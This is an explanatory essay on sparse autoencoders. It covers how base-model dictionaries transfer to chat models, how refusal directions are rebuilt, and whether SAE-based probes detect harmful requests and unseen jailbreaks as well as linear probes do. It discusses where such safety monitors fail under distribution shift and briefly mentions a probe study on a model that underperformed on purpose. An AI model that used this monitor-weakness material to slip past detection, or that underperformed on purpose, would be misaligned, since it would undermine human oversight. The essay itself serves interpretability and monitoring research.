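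The Pile SAE needs more than 32 latents to reconstruct $r$ better than a single LMSYS latent does, even though both SAEs come from the same model and the target is the same vector. A mixture of two or even five concepts in $r$ would explain the need for several latents, but it doesn't easily explain the need for so many.

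## Six model pairs: do old features activate in new places?

An SAE trained on a base model can capture much of a chat model's refusal direction, at least for Qwen1.5 0.5B when the SAE's training text is conversation. One explanation is that fine-tuning keeps the base model's features but changes when and how strongly they activate, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. The rival view is that chat training adds features the base model lacks.

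If features drift, someone reusing a base SAE still has the right directions in the dictionary but may need to update some latents' labels. Relabelling won't help with features that chat training adds, because the dictionary has no directions for them.

### Changing the text, then the model

Galichin and colleagues tested six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at three layers, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the model. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web-style text from SlimPajama.

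They measured the SAEs' FVU on the base model with SlimPajama text, then on the base model with LMSYS conversations, then on the chat model with LMSYS conversations. The first step changes only the text, and the second changes only the model. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on the chat models' activations from conversations.

| SAE | Model | Text | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Web | starting point |
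| Base | Base | Conversation | about 5 points higher |
| Base | Chat | Conversation | a further 2–3 points higher |
| Chat | Chat | Conversation | about 9 points below the previous row |

These are rough figures for all the models together. The paper gives them as percentages, which the table treats as percentage points.

Changing the text worsened reconstruction about twice as much as changing the model, and it also had the larger effect in the Mistral tests. But Galichin and colleagues report no FVU for the chat model on web text, so the 2–3 points for changing the model apply only to conversation and could be different on other text.

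The chat SAEs in this study are a better benchmark than those in the Mistral and Gemma 2 9B tests because they were trained on conversations. From the figures, they appear to reconstruct conversations at least as well as the base SAEs reconstruct web pages. Conversations are therefore probably no harder to reconstruct than web pages, and the 5 points probably come from the base SAEs' lack of training on them. The chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of the base SAEs' total, so with equal training the gap might exceed 9 points.

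The two Qwen2.5 models were an exception, as their base SAEs lost very little at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this, without testing it, to Qwen's pretraining data, which contained a lot of conversation and so would leave less for chat training to change. That could explain why changing the model did little harm. It's less clear why changing the text also did little harm, since the Qwen SAEs were trained on the same web-style text as the others. If anything, a base model that has learned a lot about conversation might have more conversational features for a web-text SAE to miss.

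The study also leaves out about the last quarter of each network, and *Llama Scope* and *DLM-Scope* found that base SAEs get worse only near the end.

Base SAEs stop working after some kinds of fine-tuning. A failure like the one on Gemma v1 2B also occurred outside language models, in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning, the original SAE's FVU rose above 1 and about 80% of its features were lost. So feature drift can at best describe the effect of some kinds of fine-tuning.

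### The case for feature drift

Galichin and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation for transfer, that fine-tuning barely changes the activations, can't be the only one. If it were, base SAEs should fail on tokens where the two models' activations differ a lot. To find such tokens, they ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept those where the cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9. The median share of these tokens across models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late ones.

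They then argue that the base SAE still reconstructs the chat activations on these tokens, but uses different latents from those active in the base model. If both claims hold, fine-tuning has recombined old features.

For the first claim, they define the explained ratio:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

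The ratio is the SAE's squared error on the chat activation divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers.

This is good evidence that the SAE captures part of what fine-tuning changed. If the change were random noise of the same size, the SAE should discard most of it, and the ratio would be close to 1 or higher.

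But a score below 1 is fairly easy to get on these tokens. They were selected for a cosine similarity below 0.9, so if the two activations have equal length, their squared distance is more than 20% of the squared length. An SAE with an error of 15% of the squared length would therefore score below 0.75 on all of them. The score also mixes the error caused by fine-tuning with the error the SAE makes anyway. You could separate the two by running the SAE on the *base* activations of the same tokens, but the paper doesn't report this.

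Accurate reconstruction also doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. These SAEs still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones.

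Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. A TopK SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 43% of the features, nearly all of them common. A base SAE might likewise reconstruct most of a chat activation while missing a rare new feature, or approximate that feature by adding several unrelated directions.

### How much do the active latents change anyway?

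To show that different latents are active in the chat model, Galichin and colleagues use the intersection ratio. If $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents active on a token in the two models, then

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The ratio is 1 if the same latents are active in both models and 0 if the models share none. Galichin and colleagues found values between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

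That looks like a major reorganisation, but Galichin and colleagues don't report how low the ratio would be after a small change unrelated to fine-tuning. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* provides a rough baseline by applying the same formula to models whose weights stay fixed while the prompt changes.

| What changes | Model weights | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
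| A few words swapped | Same | 0.78 |
| Punctuation added | Same | 0.69 |
| Irrelevant context or a format wrapper added | Same | 0.36–0.39 |
| Base model replaced by chat model, on tokens with cosine below 0.9 | Different | 0.1–0.5 |

Each prompt keeps a target phrase unchanged, and the overlap is measured at the last token of that phrase. Adding an irrelevant sentence before a request can therefore replace nearly half of the active latents without any retraining of the model. Much of the range that Galichin and colleagues found is no lower than this overlap.

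The comparison is imperfect. Galichin and colleagues selected tokens with large differences, which should lower their ratio. None of the 27 SAEs in the prompt study used TopK when tested. Added context also gives the model new information to represent, so the resulting change isn't just noise.

TopK SAEs may be especially sensitive to small changes in the activation. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out, if one new latent enters the top 100, another has to leave. The latents ranked 95th and 105th may have almost equal scores, so a slight change can swap them. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this by running paraphrased sentences through TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

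When Huang and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. Galichin and colleagues used 100 active latents, so some of the turnover they found could involve weak latents near the cutoff, which contribute little to the reconstruction.

Fine-tuning can also change latents a lot while changing activations only slightly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* trained the chat version of Gemma 3 1B further on 2,000 logical-reasoning examples. At layer 22, the activations before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.960, but the latent activities of the widest SAE had a similarity of only 0.557. The paper interprets this as a change in the model that the raw activations hide. The encoder may instead be magnifying small differences,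 because a score that drops slightly below its threshold becomes zero.

An easy, direct control would be to add a random vector to each base activation, the same length as the difference between the chat and base activations, and compute both ratios again. If features have drifted, the real change should have a much lower explained ratio than the random one. The intersection ratio would be further evidence only if it were also lower for the real change. Weighting each latent by its activity would help, because swaps near the cutoff would then have little effect.

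### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues' most specific evidence is about the refusal direction. They computed this direction at layer 15 of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and tried to rebuild it from their base SAE's latents.

They chose one set of latents whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and another whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the base model. For each set, they found the non-negative combination of decoder directions that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

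| Number of latents | Cosine similarity, chosen on the base model | Cosine similarity, chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only five latents appear in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training led the model to use different existing features for refusal.

The best-fitting combination of chat-chosen latents has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the direction's squared length that the combination recovers, which here is $0.51^2$, or about 26%, leaving 74% unexplained. The base-chosen latents recover about 12%. Both sets do better than chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would recover at most about 3% on average.

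The remainder could be spread thinly over thousands of other latents, or it could be missing from the SAE's reconstruction altogether. Reuse of existing features is an interesting claim only if a small number of them can produce the refusal direction, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions can normally produce any vector if enough latents can be active.

The comparison between the two models is also confounded because they differed in input format as well as weights. The chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received plain text with a line break after the request. A format wrapper can replace nearly half of the active latents by itself, so some of the disagreement between the two sets of latents may come from the format rather than from chat training. Running the base model with the chat template would show how much.

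Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the rebuilt directions affect behaviour. Intervening on the direction built from the 64 chat-chosen latents changed how the chat model handled harmful requests about as much as intervening on the true refusal direction. Adding the rebuilt direction during harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them. The direction built from base-chosen latents had a much weaker effect in both tests.

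This is the best evidence in the paper that the base SAE contains something relevant to refusal. The 26% of the vector it recovers seems to include much of what controls the behaviour, and the rest may partly represent harmful subject matter. But the chat-chosen direction is also closer to the true one, and that alone could explain why it works better. A fair control would be a combination of unrelated latents with the same cosine similarity of 0.51. Galichin and colleagues also don't describe what the 64 latents respond to in the base model, so it's unclear which old concepts, if any, chat training has repurposed.

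### Crosscoders and chat-only latents

Researchers who look for new features often use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It processes both models' activations on the same token and produces one list of latent activities $z_i$, but each latent has a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = b_{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = b_{\text{chat}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

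If a latent helps to reconstruct both models, both of its directions will have substantial length. If it helps only with the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method in 2024, compared the lengths with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

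Latents that score above 0.9 are "chat-only". It is tempting to read them as concepts that the model acquired in chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty produces many of them. The penalty for each latent is $z_i(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|)$, and it causes two errors.

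- In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Training saves more on the penalty by cutting the base direction to zero than it loses in reconstruction. The concept then ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.
- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a chat-only latent and one or more separate latents for the base model. The L1 penalty can be exactly the same as for a single shared latent, so training has no reason to prefer the shared one.

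To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model's. If the ratio of the first multiple to the second is close to zero, the latent is specific to the chat model. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately shows which of the two problems has occurred.

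They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the highest scores across a batch of tokens and doesn't penalise length. Representing a shared concept with two latents uses two of the kept scores instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed.

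The surviving latents make sense as parts of a chat model. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions or to stereotypes, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. They also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

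Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence near the start of the reply by 50%, compared with 6% for the less chat-specific half. Adding all of the crosscoder's latents reduced it by 78% near the start but by 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did reconstruct. The crosscoder therefore still misses much of the difference between the two models.

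These results don't contradict feature drift. A chat-only latent has a direction that helps reconstruct the chat model's activations, but not the base model's activations *on the same tokens*. Suppose both models represent harmfulness with the same direction, but only the chat model activates it at the end of a harmful request. A good crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the tokens where both models activate the direction and a chat-only latent for the end of the request. The chat-only latent would pass all the tests above, even though the chat model is only activating an old feature in a new place.

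Old features may often activate in new places. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, which ordinary web text doesn't contain. Chat training may teach the model to copy information to those tokens, where the base model represents it only at the words it comes from. Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in new places.

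Correcting for the L1 errors can also leave too *few* chat-only latents. Training favours a latent that modestly improves both reconstructions over one that greatly improves a single reconstruction, so a crosscoder's limited latents go first to shared concepts. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent for the trained behaviour in only four or five of the ten, depending on the number of active latents. A crosscoder that reserved latents for differences between the models found one in all ten.

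### What would separate the two views

Training one SAE on each model and looking for latents without a match won't settle the question, because SAEs trained with different random seeds also have unmatched latents. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs that differed only in their seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. A chat latent with no match in a base SAE could easily be unmatched because of the seed rather than a difference between the models.

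A more informative test would search for a chat-only direction in the base model, using far more varied text than the original comparison. If the feature has drifted, some passages should strongly activate the direction and have something in common, whereas a new feature should show only weak, scattered activity in the base model. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ward and colleagues that fits the first pattern. A direction already present in a base model became stronger after reasoning training and made the model backtrack. The persona latents in GPT-4o's base SAE are a similar case. Researchers would need to decide in advance how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature, since fine-tuning could rotate a feature by 30 or 40 degrees.

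Intervening on the base model would add causal evidence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes such a test for Llama and Qwen models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. They used another language model to judge how similar the effects were. If a direction has a clear effect in one model and its translation has none in the other, the feature is probably exclusive to the first.

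For a base and chat pair, a failure to transfer would favour the new-feature view. A success would be harder to interpret, because the base model's later layers might resemble the chat model's closely enough to respond to a direction that the base model never activates by itself. This test therefore works best together with the search through varied text.

A first check for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, which needs no new training, is to pass all the harmful and harmless requests through the base SAE and compare the reconstructed refusal direction with the true one. This uses all the SAE's latents rather than a chosen 64, as Kissane and colleagues did for Qwen. A cosine similarity near 1 would mean that the SAE preserves the direction but divides it among many latents. If the similarity stayed near 0.5, most of the direction would be in the SAE's error. The next step would be to train a small dictionary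 on that error and test whether a few of its latents are active on harmful requests and control refusal.

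## Detecting harmful requests when the jailbreak is new

A dictionary can contain roughly the right directions and still be a poor basis for a monitor. A monitor for harmful requests also has to work on jailbreaks its builders have never seen. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on this task in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025). A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, did better than the SAE latents.

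They had expected the SAEs to have an advantage. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the entries of an activation, $w^\top x + c$, and a high score means "harmful". It has thousands of weights, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A $k$-sparse probe computes a weighted sum of only $k$ latents. If latents stand for meaningful concepts, this probe should have to rely on concepts like danger or violence, which are present no matter which jailbreak is used.

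### Two shifts in one experiment

Smith and colleagues trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user intended harm. A harmful prompt keeps that label even if its jailbreak gets the model to comply, so the task differs from predicting refusal.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team added one of four jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. They also wrote difficult harmless prompts, which ask the model to do something innocuous with a harmful text, such as count its words.

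The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set had two new jailbreaks, two new innocuous tasks and prompts from other sources. These sources included AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and a set of prompts that sound toxic but are harmless. To make the test harder, the team preferred weaker jailbreaks for training. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test.

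"OOD" here means outside the probe's training distribution. The SAEs also faced a distribution shift, because Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had not been trained on conversations. Comparing different probe inputs helps separate the two shifts.

| Probe's input | Prompts like the probe's training set | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | neither shift | the probe's shift |
| Latents of the original SAE | the SAE's shift | both shifts |
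| Latents of an SAE fine-tuned on chat | the SAE's shift, reduced | the probe's shift, and the SAE's, reduced |

The raw activations don't pass through an SAE, so the top row shows how hard the probe's shift is by itself.

### Linear probes barely noticed the new jailbreaks

The scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. The model's activations therefore contain the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a probe can extract it with a weighted sum.

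Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. A $k$-sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and was nearly perfect on the validation prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the OOD prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the probe with fewer weights would generalise better. The results were similar whether they chose the latents by the difference in average activity between harmful and harmless prompts or by a regression with an L1 penalty.

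The linear probe's success surprised the researchers too. Probes also take very little compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion. It also finds that probes are competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks.

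### What the reconstruction leaves out

A sparse probe might fail because it uses too few latents, or because the SAE has lost information. To find out which, Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the probe on the original activation $x$. The table shows how much performance fell, presumably in AUROC.

| SAE | Training prompts | Test prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
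|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction is almost as good as the original on familiar prompts, but on new ones the AUROC drops by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.951. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the probe puts about 49 in the wrong order instead of one.

This probe has no limit on the number of latents and can use any direction in the reconstruction. The SAE computes $\hat{x}$ from $x$ alone, so $\hat{x}$ can't contain anything that $x$ lacks. For any probe direction $w$,

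$$w^\top x = w^\top \hat{x} + w^\top (x - \hat{x})$$

Dropping the second term makes detection worse on OOD prompts, which suggests that the term holds part of the signal that still works when the jailbreak changes. If it were small and unrelated to harmfulness, dropping it would do little damage. This loss doesn't appear on familiar prompts, probably because HarmBench and Alpaca differ in so many ways that the reconstruction keeps enough of those differences to tell them apart.

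This argument doesn't rule out that the probe trained on reconstructions learned a direction that works only for the training jailbreaks, even though the reconstructions also preserve a better one. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found this problem with raw activations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on a chat model that was deliberately underperforming. It scored 0.606, while a probe trained on examples of the underperformance scored 0.869 on a 100-dimensional reduction of the same activations. The activations therefore contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction. Smith and colleagues could check for this by training a probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the rest.

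Bricken and colleagues also found evidence that an SAE's error can contain this kind of information. They trained a classifier for harmful biology prompts on the error alone, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations. They suspect that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves some of every feature in the error. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs don't use that penalty, so shrinkage is a less likely explanation for the DeepMind result.

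### Five ways to train on conversations

Smith and colleagues wondered whether the SAEs did badly because they had never seen the chat model's replies. This was reasonable, since an SAE trained on conversations had captured refusal in Qwen much better than one trained on web text. They tried several repairs:

- training a new SAE from scratch on chat data alone;
- fine-tuning a finished Gemma Scope SAE on chat data, starting from either the base or the chat version;
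- starting the fine-tuning from a point before the end of the original training, to keep the total number of steps equal;
- resetting some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were too committed to old concepts to learn new ones;
- adding the harmful and harmless prompts from the probe's own training set to the fine-tuning data.

Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probe, and the best single latent came close to the linear probe in some cases. But the choice of training recipe made no systematic difference to the probes. Smith and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining text on some chat data, which takes the least compute. The Gemma Scope 2 suite later used this approach.

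Fine-tuning helped the reconstruction less, reducing its loss on OOD prompts by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. It therefore seems to have helped mainly by using fewer latents to represent information the SAE already preserved, and much less by recovering information the SAE had discarded.

Surprisingly, adding the probe's own prompts did not help. If the SAE lacked a latent for harmful intent only because harmful requests were rare in its training text, these prompts should have been the best fix. Anthropic's team did get more specific biology latents by adding biology text. Perhaps ordinary conversations already contained enough harmful requests, or a few thousand extra prompts were too few to matter. The test may also have been too noisy to detect a modest gain, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge.

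The team also measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and predict its activity, giving more weight to latents that activate often. The SAEs with reset latents scored lower, possibly because the new latents had much less training than those they replaced.

### Why might latents generalise worse?

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and guess that several are true at once:

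- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may represent the concepts involved messily.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- Accidental patterns in the training prompts may have latents too, in which case a sparse probe has no particular reason to prefer the real concept.

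The reconstruction test favours the explanation that the SAE is missing directions. Under the other three explanations, the SAE could preserve all the relevant information, and a linear probe on $\hat{x}$ should then do as well as one on $x$.

SAEs can do worse than linear probes even on simple concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, and each concept in the test matches exactly one feature. Linear probes detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The test covered the 4,096 most common features, and the probes faced no distribution shift. A new jailbreak may also present a familiar kind of request in an unfamiliar combination. In the toy models of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both linear probes and SAEs fail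 on new combinations of known concepts.

Latents can respond to accidental patterns in the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts from Alpaca included questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions. Smith and colleagues then removed this and other formatting differences. The clean-up also helped the linear probe, so its score of 0.999 may be partly due to an SAE having revealed the problem, though the team thinks other methods would have found it eventually.

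### Is this a fair test of SAEs?

In an online discussion of the study, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that sparse probes don't test how good a dictionary is. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of these concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. In Marks's view, the experiment tests the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and this claim never had very strong support. In a fairer test, a person would read the latents' labels and decide which latents the classifier may use.

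Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concepts. Nanda added that the team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of other failed applications and known faults such as absorption.

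Another commenter suggested that the model may have its own concept of harm, which mostly matches the benchmark's labels. An SAE that captured this concept faithfully would then score below a probe fitted to the labels, even though its latent might better predict what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict refusals rather than the benchmark's labels. This would better test whether an SAE describes the model, but a misuse monitor still needs to detect what people consider harmful.

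Marks's objection to the sparse probes is a good one, but it doesn't apply to the reconstruction test, which doesn't limit the number of concepts and still shows a loss.

### A "living room" latent that only reads English

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, mostly using the base Gemma 2 9B model and Gemma Scope SAEs trained on that model's activations. Using SAEs on the model they were trained on removes one of the complications in the DeepMind study.

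Eight of the tasks used altered test prompts. Some were in a new language, some changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and some were harder versions of grammar and logic problems. A linear probe (logistic regression on raw activations) generally beat the SAE probe on these prompts. Latents can therefore generalise badly even when the SAE matches the model.

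One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent had not learned an accidental pattern, but its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, although correct for English text.

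Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a test close to the one Marks would consider fair. For three of the tasks, they took the eight latents that best separated the two classes and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the OOD score by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a logic task. Both gains were small compared with the drop caused by the new prompts, so they concluded that most of the problem came from latents that were relevant but narrow.

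In a safety monitor, a latent that is too narrow may be harder to notice than one that tracks harmful requests only by accident. The label of a question-mark latent makes it clear that the latent has nothing to do with harm. A latent labelled "requests for dangerous instructions" looks right even if it detects only some of those requests, and finding the gap requires testing it in other languages and formats.

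### Good latents that the search doesn't find

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chat version of Gemma 2 has a latent for *answerability*, meaning whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They searched the Gemma Scope chat SAEs using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. The best single latents classified new SQuAD examples with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% for linear probes.

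They then tried the same latents on four other kinds of question. At layer 31:

- On IDK, which resembles SQuAD, a few latents matched the linear probe.
- On equations with missing variables, both several latents and the probe did well.
- On questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, some latents did fairly well, but the probe did badly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

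The abstract of an earlier version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* says that SAE features' generalization ranged from "almost random to outperforming residual stream probes". The probes' out-of-distribution accuracy also varied a lot depending on which SQuAD examples Heindrich and colleagues used to train them.

The dictionary did contain useful latents for BoolQ. When Heindrich and colleagues searched on BoolQ itself, they found one that was over 80% accurate, but the SQuAD search had not picked it. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on other datasets. The data may be part of the problem, because the unanswerable BoolQ questions were made by pairing a question with the wrong passage, and questions can be unanswerable for other reasons.

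A monitor built on an SAE can therefore fail even when the SAE has latents that capture the concept. Better SAE training wouldn't necessarily help, because the person choosing the latents only has examples from before the new jailbreak and needs latents that will work on it.

### Where SAE probes have done better

Classifiers can also combine evidence from a whole prompt, for example by taking each latent's highest activity at any token. Bricken and colleagues did this with an SAE trained largely on biology text. Their classifier scored 0.96 on harmful biology prompts translated into other languages or encodings, while one based on raw activations scored 0.90. They also found that if a model was trained with markers for the human and the assistant, the SAE's training text and the classifier's examples needed them too.

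However, the raw-activation classifier was a weak baseline. It took the highest value of each entry in the activation across the prompt, and single entries have no clear meaning, so their maximum isn't very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. SAE probes that combined tokens beat a linear probe on the last token in 19.6% of tasks. When the baseline probe could also learn how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

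In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o. To correct for the shift to chat, they then fine-tuned it on the chat version with 7.7 billion tokens of conversation. With enough labelled examples, probes on its latents detected harassment, violence and false answers better than ordinary linear probes. They also tested whether probes trained on English worked on other languages, and whether probes trained on single messages worked on conversations. Even after the SAE's fine-tuning, its probes generalised worse in two of the four comparisons than linear probes that had done equally well on familiar data, and most of the difficulty came from other languages.

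A commercial project found the opposite. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses and other personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. The training examples were synthetic, for privacy reasons, but the test used real messages in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE latents found considerably more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

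Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the study also differs from the others in ways that could explain it. The detector judged each token separately instead of the whole prompt. The SAE had only 32,768 latents, so it may have split concepts less finely, and its training text included Japanese. In a related test on English alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. Personal information is also easier to define than harmful intent, and an SAE trained on web text has many chances to learn about names and addresses.

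### Holding out whole datasets

The near-perfect linear probe in the DeepMind study now looks less representative. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Fomin trained probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe scored 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when they came from a dataset left out of training.

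The DeepMind test may have been easier than it seemed. Smith and colleagues trained on HarmBench and took some of their new harmful prompts from AdvBench, and Fomin found that these two datasets lie close together in Llama's activations. The probe caught 71% of harmful prompts on average when it could train on one of the two datasets, but only 45% when both were left out. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with an AUROC. The DeepMind test also included new jailbreaks and misleading harmless prompts. Still, a score of 0.999 on somewhat related data doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect a new kind of attack.

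Fomin also compared raw activations with SAE latents on three models.

| Model | Accuracy with raw activations | Accuracy with SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 42 | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The Gemma result is an exception to the usual pattern, but it may reflect the threshold more than the concepts. Gemma's raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.920 on new datasets, slightly higher than Llama's 0.912, so it ranked prompts just as well. Its accuracy was much lower because the standard cut-off of 0.5 was a poor fit for the new datasets. Fomin gives no AUROC for the Gemma SAE probe, so it is unclear whether its latents separate the prompts better.

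To look for accidental patterns, Fomin measured how much each latent's weight $w_j$ in the probe depended on a single dataset. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after leaving out dataset $i$, the latent's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

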